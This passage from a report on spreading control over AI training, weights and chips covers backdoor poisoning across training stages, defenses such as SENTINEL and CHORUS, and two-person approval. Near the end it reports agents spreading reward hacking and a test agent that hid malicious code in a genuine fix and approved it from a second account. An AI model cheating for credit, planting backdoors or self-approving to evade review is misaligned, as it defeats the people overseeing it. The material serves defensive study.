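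The judge also made mistakes, rejecting about a quarter of the good answers in one test. A larger judge accepted nearly all of the good answers, but it also accepted 37% of answers containing the irrelevant phrase, compared with under 4% for the smaller one. None of the attacks tried to deceive the judge, and Blagoev and colleagues warn that an attacker might find wording that does. If all the participants used the same judge, that wording would work against all of them, just as the altered website deceived all of Bybit's signers.

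### One attacker at two stages of training

Companies usually train a language model in several steps. The model first learns from a large body of text, then learns to imitate good answers, and then learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Different suppliers may provide the data for each step. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who poison the data at more than one step. They assumed that a trusted company ran the training, so their results do not directly measure the danger of having different parties run the steps.

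Poisoning only the imitation step appeared harmless, because later clean training on people's choices reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. With one training method, poisoning only the data on people's choices worked 92.8% of the time, and splitting the same total amount of poison between the two steps worked every time. With another method, poisoning either step alone had very little effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models.

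Somebody who tests each step separately may conclude that every step is safe, which Sanderson and colleagues call the single-attacker illusion. The clean training had only made the first backdoor inactive, and poison in the next step could revive it. So a developer who finds that a backdoor no longer responds cannot be sure it is gone.

Two attackers with different triggers and no common plan helped each other much less. The danger came mainly from one attacker with access to both steps. In an open network, such an attacker could join under two names and appear on the list of participants as two independent parties.

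### Checking the signals between stages

SENTINEL is a system for catching participants who disrupt a pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis place checking machines between the stages, so that every activation and gradient passes through one. Each checker keeps a running average of recent signals and measures how far each new signal departs from it. The system bans a machine that repeatedly sends unusual signals, and immediately bans one that sends an extremely abnormal signal.

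False accusations are a particular problem in a pipeline. If one machine sends bad numbers, the honest machines after it will produce strange results too. When a checker finds bad numbers, it notifies the later checkers so that they don't flag the machines that received them.

In the main test, 128 machines trained a model with 0.6 billion weights, and a quarter of the machines at each stage were hostile. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of hostile machines that the system catches (recall) with the share of its accusations that are correct (precision):

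F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The system scored above 90% against 16 of the 24 attacks and between 85% and 90% against another four. It never detected the remaining four, which were all mild changes to the gradients.

The four undetected attacks did less damage than the score suggests. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 3.82 without an attack and at most 3.99 under any of these four. SENTINEL reduced the loss under the worst attack from 11.76, about what random guessing would give, to 3.81.

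The paper's introduction describes the scores as consistently above 90%, but they were lower in several harder tests. The table shows how the system performed when hostile machines used a mixture of attacks.

| Model | Hostile machines caught | Correct accusations | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, three sets of text | 87.2–92.3% | 81.8–91.9% | 86.7–89.5% |
| 0.4 billion weights, Llama 4 design | 92.3% | 73.5% | 81.8% |
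| 1 billion weights, DeepSeek design | 97.2% | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| 4 billion weights, 176 machines | 68.6% | 94.9% | 79.6% |

SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the hostile machines with the 4-billion-weight model, but the model's loss was only about 0.05 higher than without an attack. SENTINEL therefore protected training from collapse more reliably than it identified attackers.

Duplicating the work would catch more of them, because one machine would repeat another's calculation and any difference would reveal tampering. Dolatabadi and colleagues give this approach a perfect score but note that it halves training speed. Few projects could easily accept that, since their main difficulty is keeping up with data centers.

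### An honest majority at every stage

SENTINEL depends on four assumptions. The checkers must be trustworthy, and the machines at the first and last stages must be honest, because they handle the text and calculate the error. Fewer than half of the machines at each stage in between may be hostile. Only honest machines may take part in a warm-up period, when the checkers learn what normal signals look like. In the main test, the warm-up lasted for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training steps.

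Even if only a small share of the whole network is hostile, some stages may lack an honest majority. In the main test, the researchers placed exactly two hostile machines among the eight at each stage. If a network instead assigned machines at random from a large pool in which a quarter were hostile, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of 14 middle stages, with eight machines each, lacked an honest majority. With 32 machines at each stage, the chance would be about 3%. A project can therefore make an honest majority at every stage much more likely by recruiting more machines for each stage, provided that one attacker does not own many of them.

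SENTINEL is also less reliable when many attackers cooperate. It continued to work when up to 60% of the hostile machines acted together, but beyond that it flagged many more honest machines as hostile. In the main test, only a quarter of the hostile machines were active at a time.

### Would it catch a quiet backdoor?

SENTINEL would probably catch a backdoor less reliably than it would catch disruption. It checks for abnormal signals during training, but the attack by Ersoy and colleagues left the model's ordinary performance almost unchanged. If the trigger never appears in the honest training text, the signals it would produce never reach the checkers. They might detect a large change to the attacker's layers, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to keep the changes small.

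Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected tampering can move the finished model only a limited distance from a good solution. This is reassuring about the model's average error, but it does not rule out backdoors, because a model can do well on average and still behave dangerously in response to one rare word. The researchers acknowledge that backdoors remain a threat and that they mainly aimed to prevent disruption. Neither team tested SENTINEL against the backdoor.

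### Who controls the checkers

The paper proposes running the checks on machines that already pass signals between the stages. It calls these machines "centrally controlled" because the network's coordinator manages them, rather than volunteers. They are also cheap to rent, at about 15 cents an hour in the paper's example, compared with $1.21 for a training machine. One test used 32 checkers for 128 training machines, but if one coordinator runs all 32, an attacker needs to capture only that coordinator.

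Those checkers would be a more valuable target than any training machine, because every signal passes through them and they can ban participants. When they detect tampering, they can replace a signal with a stored one. An attacker who controlled them could exclude honest machines, approve hostile ones or change the signals directly. SENTINEL makes it harder for a stranger to capture the model but gives the coordinator more power over it. The researchers say that if volunteers ran the checks, the network would need a way to authenticate them, which they leave to later work.

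Whoever coordinates the training may still have most of the control. At one point during the training of Pluralis-8B, Pluralis's public dashboard showed that the company operated 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. Anyone could apply to join, but somebody who captured Pluralis would have controlled nearly all of that computing power. A company may reasonably supply most of the computing power while it develops a new system, and its share could fall as more people join.

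In September 2026, Pluralis tested a model with 13 billion weights on a new version of Agora. Devices now sent activations directly to one another instead of through central machines. This removed a point of control, but also the place for SENTINEL's checkers. Either the company would have to put trusted machines back between the stages, or the participants would have to check one another.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) developed a way for participants to do that when each has a complete copy of the model. They simulated 16 organizations that trained a model further without a central server, exchanging updates only with their neighbors. One of the 16 planted a backdoor that made models refuse any request containing a trigger. The honest organizations' models picked up the backdoor and passed it on, and in the worst-affected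 model it eventually worked 78% of the time.

In a defense called CHORUS, each organization puts test questions to the models its neighbors send and shares the results with the others that received the same model. They reject the model if a majority find it suspicious or if it fails a second test. The backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and the organizations wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest models.

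CHORUS needs an honest majority in every neighborhood, and the researchers tested it only against backdoors that cause refusals. It also needs a complete model, because it works by asking the model questions and reading the answers. A participant in a pipeline holds only some of the layers, which cannot answer questions alone, so the participants would first have to assemble the whole model or find somebody they all trusted to test it.

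## Proposals to put AI weights and chips under several keys

A company that trains a model in its own data center can distribute control afterwards by requiring several parties to agree before anyone copies the weights, runs the model or changes what its chips will do. The parties might be two colleagues in one office or a group of rival governments.

| Proposal | Who would hold power | What an attacker would need | Maturity |
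|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Employees of one company | Two employees, or the system that enforces the rule | In use |
| Weights divided by cryptography | Several organizations | Enough of them to rebuild the weights | Research on small models |
| Chips with jointly set rules | Several governments | Enough governments, or a way around the chips | Designs |
| Divided authority | Public institutions and competing suppliers | Several of them at once | Policy proposals |

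### Two employees

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for the weights of its most capable models. Under these controls, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to make it less likely that a single stolen account would expose the weights.

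How much protection a system gets from requiring a second person to approve access depends on how many people can request or approve it. Suppose that any member of a group can request access, any other member can approve it, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance each year of winning over each member. The attacker's chance of winning over at least two members in a year is 8.9% in a group of 50 and 1.7% in a group of 20. If one member could get access alone, the attacker's chance of success with the group of 50 would be 39%.

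RAND (2024), an American research institute, recommends such limits in a report that describes five levels of security for model weights. The third level, meant to stop organized criminals and disgruntled employees, allows at most 20 people to copy the weights and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass their approval. LiteLLM's approval rule did not meet this last requirement, because one owner's credential could switch it off.

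RAND also suggests limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. In its example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, and at most 50 accounts have this quota. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, and 50 working together would need 20 months. But a compressed copy or part of a model may be nearly as useful as the whole, so RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller. That cuts the 20 months to at most two. Anthropic has a preliminary limit on outgoing data. Like a timelock, such a limit gives other people a chance to notice a theft after the attacker has defeated the approval rule.

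### Who the two-person rule leaves out

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still listed approval by a second employee, but it excluded nation-states and "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that Anthropic's protections aim to stop. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That appears to include everyone whose requests the two-person rule is supposed to check. The rule may well stop one of them acting alone, but Anthropic does not promise that it will. Until May 2025, the explicit exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to Anthropic's own list of policy changes.

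Little had changed by August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's next report, found that two-person approval was one of ten listed controls and that nation-state attackers were still out of scope. Anthropic said that no developer of leading models could yet stop them. It also withheld caveats about six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions.

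Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.

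Even if a rule requiring two approvals is perfectly enforced, both approvers work for the same company, and an executive who can dismiss them may be able to get both approvals with one instruction. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that once AI can do the work of large research teams, companies will probably need controls that restrict every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO." Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not.

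Outsiders can also pressure the approvers. RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten them or their family. A spy can instead pretend to work for a cause the employee already supports. For example, an employee who thinks the company is too secretive might help someone posing as a campaigner for openness. A second approver helps only if the outsider needs a separate threat or story for that person.

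Someone could also gain access to an AI system through the companies that own the computers it runs on. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access, but its customers then depend on several companies to enforce the same rule.

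A lock on the weights also doesn't control who uses the model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labeling suppliers had obtained an access key and used models they weren't supposed to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, so no one had to request the approval that would have revealed the problem.

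### Weights that nobody can read

Several organizations could share control of a model by encrypting its weights and dividing the decryption key among them with Shamir's secret sharing. This takes few resources, but it protects only the stored copy. To run the model, somebody has to decrypt the weights on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can then copy them.

Multi-party computation avoids this by letting several parties run a model while each sees only random-looking pieces of its weights. Suppose a secret weight w is 5 and a secret input x is 3. Two parties hold pieces of each number that add up to it, such as 12 and −7 for the weight. They need to multiply w by x without revealing either. Before they start, they receive pieces of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They then reveal only the differences

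d = w − a and e = x − b

and use them to calculate pieces of

c + d × b + e × a + d × e = w × x

If a is 9 and b is 1, then c is 9, d is −4 and e is 2, and the sum is 9 − 4 + 18 − 8 = 15. The differences d and e reveal nothing about w or x, because a and b could have been any numbers and the parties never use them again.

A language model needs billions of multiplications for every word, along with other operations that are harder to do on pieces. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues used three parties to run a model with 7 billion weights, which took about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. An ordinary graphics processor runs a model of that size thousands of times faster. *SIGMA* (2024) cut the time to roughly 40 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, using two parties and a preparation stage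 that supplies the random numbers.

The method may therefore suit a small model that makes a few important decisions, but it is far too slow for a popular assistant. It also assumes that enough parties are honest. In PUMA's design, any two of the three parties could steal the weights by combining their pieces. If all three ran their pieces on the same cloud service, an attacker might need to capture only that service.

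A more basic problem is that the developer usually trains the model before dividing the weights, so it has seen them all, just as the dealer of a split key has seen the whole key. If the developer keeps a copy, or a thief already has one, dividing the weights doesn't protect them. Training the model by multi-party computation would solve this, but training takes far more calculation than answering a question.

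Dividing the weights also leaves open what the parties will use the model for. They could all agree to run it for a dictator.

### Chips whose rules need several signatures

Controls on chips could govern what people do with a model as well as who holds it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025), the first of three papers, proposes adding two components to each AI chip. One is a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the chip and checks its work against a set of rules. The other is an enclosure that protects the chip and the processor from physical tampering. The second paper favors a design in which data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor, so it can block work that breaks the rules.

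The rules might limit the size of a training run, or require a model to pass safety tests before anyone can use it. Because the rules are software, governments could update them as AI changes. The third paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compares two kinds of treaty. In one, the chips only produce evidence that their owners have kept the treaty. In the other, the chips enforce the treaty automatically, and the parties change the rules by sending cryptographically signed updates.

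If seven governments take part and any five can sign an update, an attacker who wanted to relax the rules would have to win over five of them, steal five keys or find a flaw in the chips. Three governments could block any change. The harm from a deadlock depends on what the chips do without a new signature. If they keep following the old rules, three governments can prevent the others from fixing a rule that has become dangerous or useless. If the chips need a new permit every month, three governments can shut down everyone's AI. It might be safest to let most rules continue by default and require renewal only for the riskiest uses, but then the governments must agree on which uses those are.

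Sovereign governments can also depend on one another. If three of the seven rely on one powerful ally for their defense, that ally needs to persuade only one other government to reach five votes. The officials who hold the keys can also be threatened, although a government can protect a handful of officials better than a company can protect its engineers.

A single compromised hardware maker could undermine the whole treaty. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing could let somebody bypass all seven signatures. Governments have planted such flaws before. RAND describes how American and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and compromised its products. They read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades, even though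 each customer had its own machines and keys.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open so that every government can inspect it. That would have made Crypto AG's deception harder. But inspecting a design does not prove that a particular chip matches it. Jia Tan exploited the same gap in xz, whose released packages did not match its public code. Governments could take apart randomly chosen chips and buy guarantee processors from several makers.

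The second paper estimated in 2025 that such mechanisms could be in use by 2027. Engineers might have simple versions ready by then, but getting rival governments to trust and adopt them looks much harder. Some of the technology is appearing within single companies. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. It could detect a secretly substituted model, but it doesn't give outsiders a say over which model the company runs.

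Chips sold before such a treaty would remain outside it unless their owners registered or surrendered them. Someone could train a model under the rules, copy the weights and run them on older chips. Knowledge spreads even more easily than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can convey some of the methods that improve AI systems. If better methods let people train a dangerous model on fewer chips, the chips outside the treaty will matter more each year.

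### Dividing authority among institutions

Chip rules would also do little to stop a government that obeyed them while using AI against its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers this danger. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped them by refusing. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a leader may no longer need their cooperation. In threshold terms, a thousand people who could each refuse would be replaced by copies of one obedient model, which together amount to a single keyholder.

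The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, which works like a backdoor and may survive after an army or a ministry starts using the system. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves, leaving everyone else unable to resist.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with a coup, technical checks to enforce them, and wider distribution of capabilities. Legislatures, courts and independent auditors would need access to AI good enough to check the executive's systems. Governments would buy from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden backdoor could not affect every system.

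Whether several suppliers make a country safer depends on how much damage one captured supplier can do. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's AI systems, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each one. If a coup needs most of the army, the attacker must capture at least three suppliers, and the chance of that is 0.4%, compared with 10% if one company supplied the whole army. But if a quarter of the army is enough, the attacker needs only one of the four, and the chance of capturing at least one is 34%.

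The four may also be less independent than they appear, because they could all adapt the same underlying model, run on the same cloud service or, like Anthropic and OpenAI, answer to the same government.

Most democracies already have the institutions in this proposal, so in one sense it is more mature than the chips. But those institutions work slowly. Judge Lin took six months to overturn the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and a coup could be over in a day. A court can still deter people who expect to face it afterwards. To stop a coup in progress, a person or body outside the executive would need the technical means to halt its AI systems, and would then become a target for capture too.

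### When the approvers are AI models

All these schemes need people to read requests carefully, and companies have begun to give some of that work to AI. Anthropic has used Claude since 2025 to help review routine code changes, including in projects that protect its weights. An AI approver doesn't get tired, and no one can coerce it by threatening its family. It can also read every line of a long request, which few human signers do.

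But several AI approvers may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Using better models may therefore make the approvers less independent, even if each one becomes more reliable.

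Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A judge may therefore be too lenient toward work by a similar model.

Suppose three AI approvers each wrongly accept 10% of disguised requests, and any two can approve. If their errors are independent, the group accepts 2.8% of these requests. Now suppose 5% of the requests would deceive all three, and the remaining errors are independent. Each approver still has a 10% error rate when tested alone, but the group now accepts 5.8%. An attacker who learns which requests deceive all three can use only those and succeed every time. If the approvers are open-weight models, the attacker can look for such requests on a private computer without alerting anyone.

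AI approvers can also lead one another to misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied agents that cheat to get credit for a task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this.

Vaid tested agents doing tasks, not agents approving requests, so the figure may be different for approvers. If it does apply to them, voting one after another in the open could be worse than having a single approver. Suppose a request needs two of three approvals, and each approver has a 10% chance of accepting a disguised request, which rises to 94% once an earlier approver has accepted it. The group would then accept about 18% of disguised requests. Hiding approvers' votes from one another would avoid this problem, but similar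 models would still make the same mistakes.

An AI agent that makes a request may also be able to approve it by posing as someone else. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent with internet access tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, it hid the code in a genuine fix and used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A two-person rule needs a reliable way to check that the second person is someone else, which is harder when one agent can open many accounts.

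*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines whether methods that break up price-fixing cartels could work on AI agents. Regulators often promise immunity to the first company that confesses, and a designer could similarly reward the first agent that reports a conspiracy. Some agencies rotate inspectors so that they do not grow too close to the companies they inspect, but rotating AI approvers would achieve little if the replacements were copies of the same model. Punishing a dishonest agent is also difficult, because its owner can make a slightly altered copy and present it as new.

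A safer rule would require approval from both a person and an AI model. If the person accepts 10% of disguised requests and the group of models accepts 5.8%, both would accept about 0.6% of them, assuming their errors are independent. For their errors to be independent, the person would have to read the original request. Someone who reads only the AI's summary is in the same position as Bybit's signers, who approved what a compromised website showed them.
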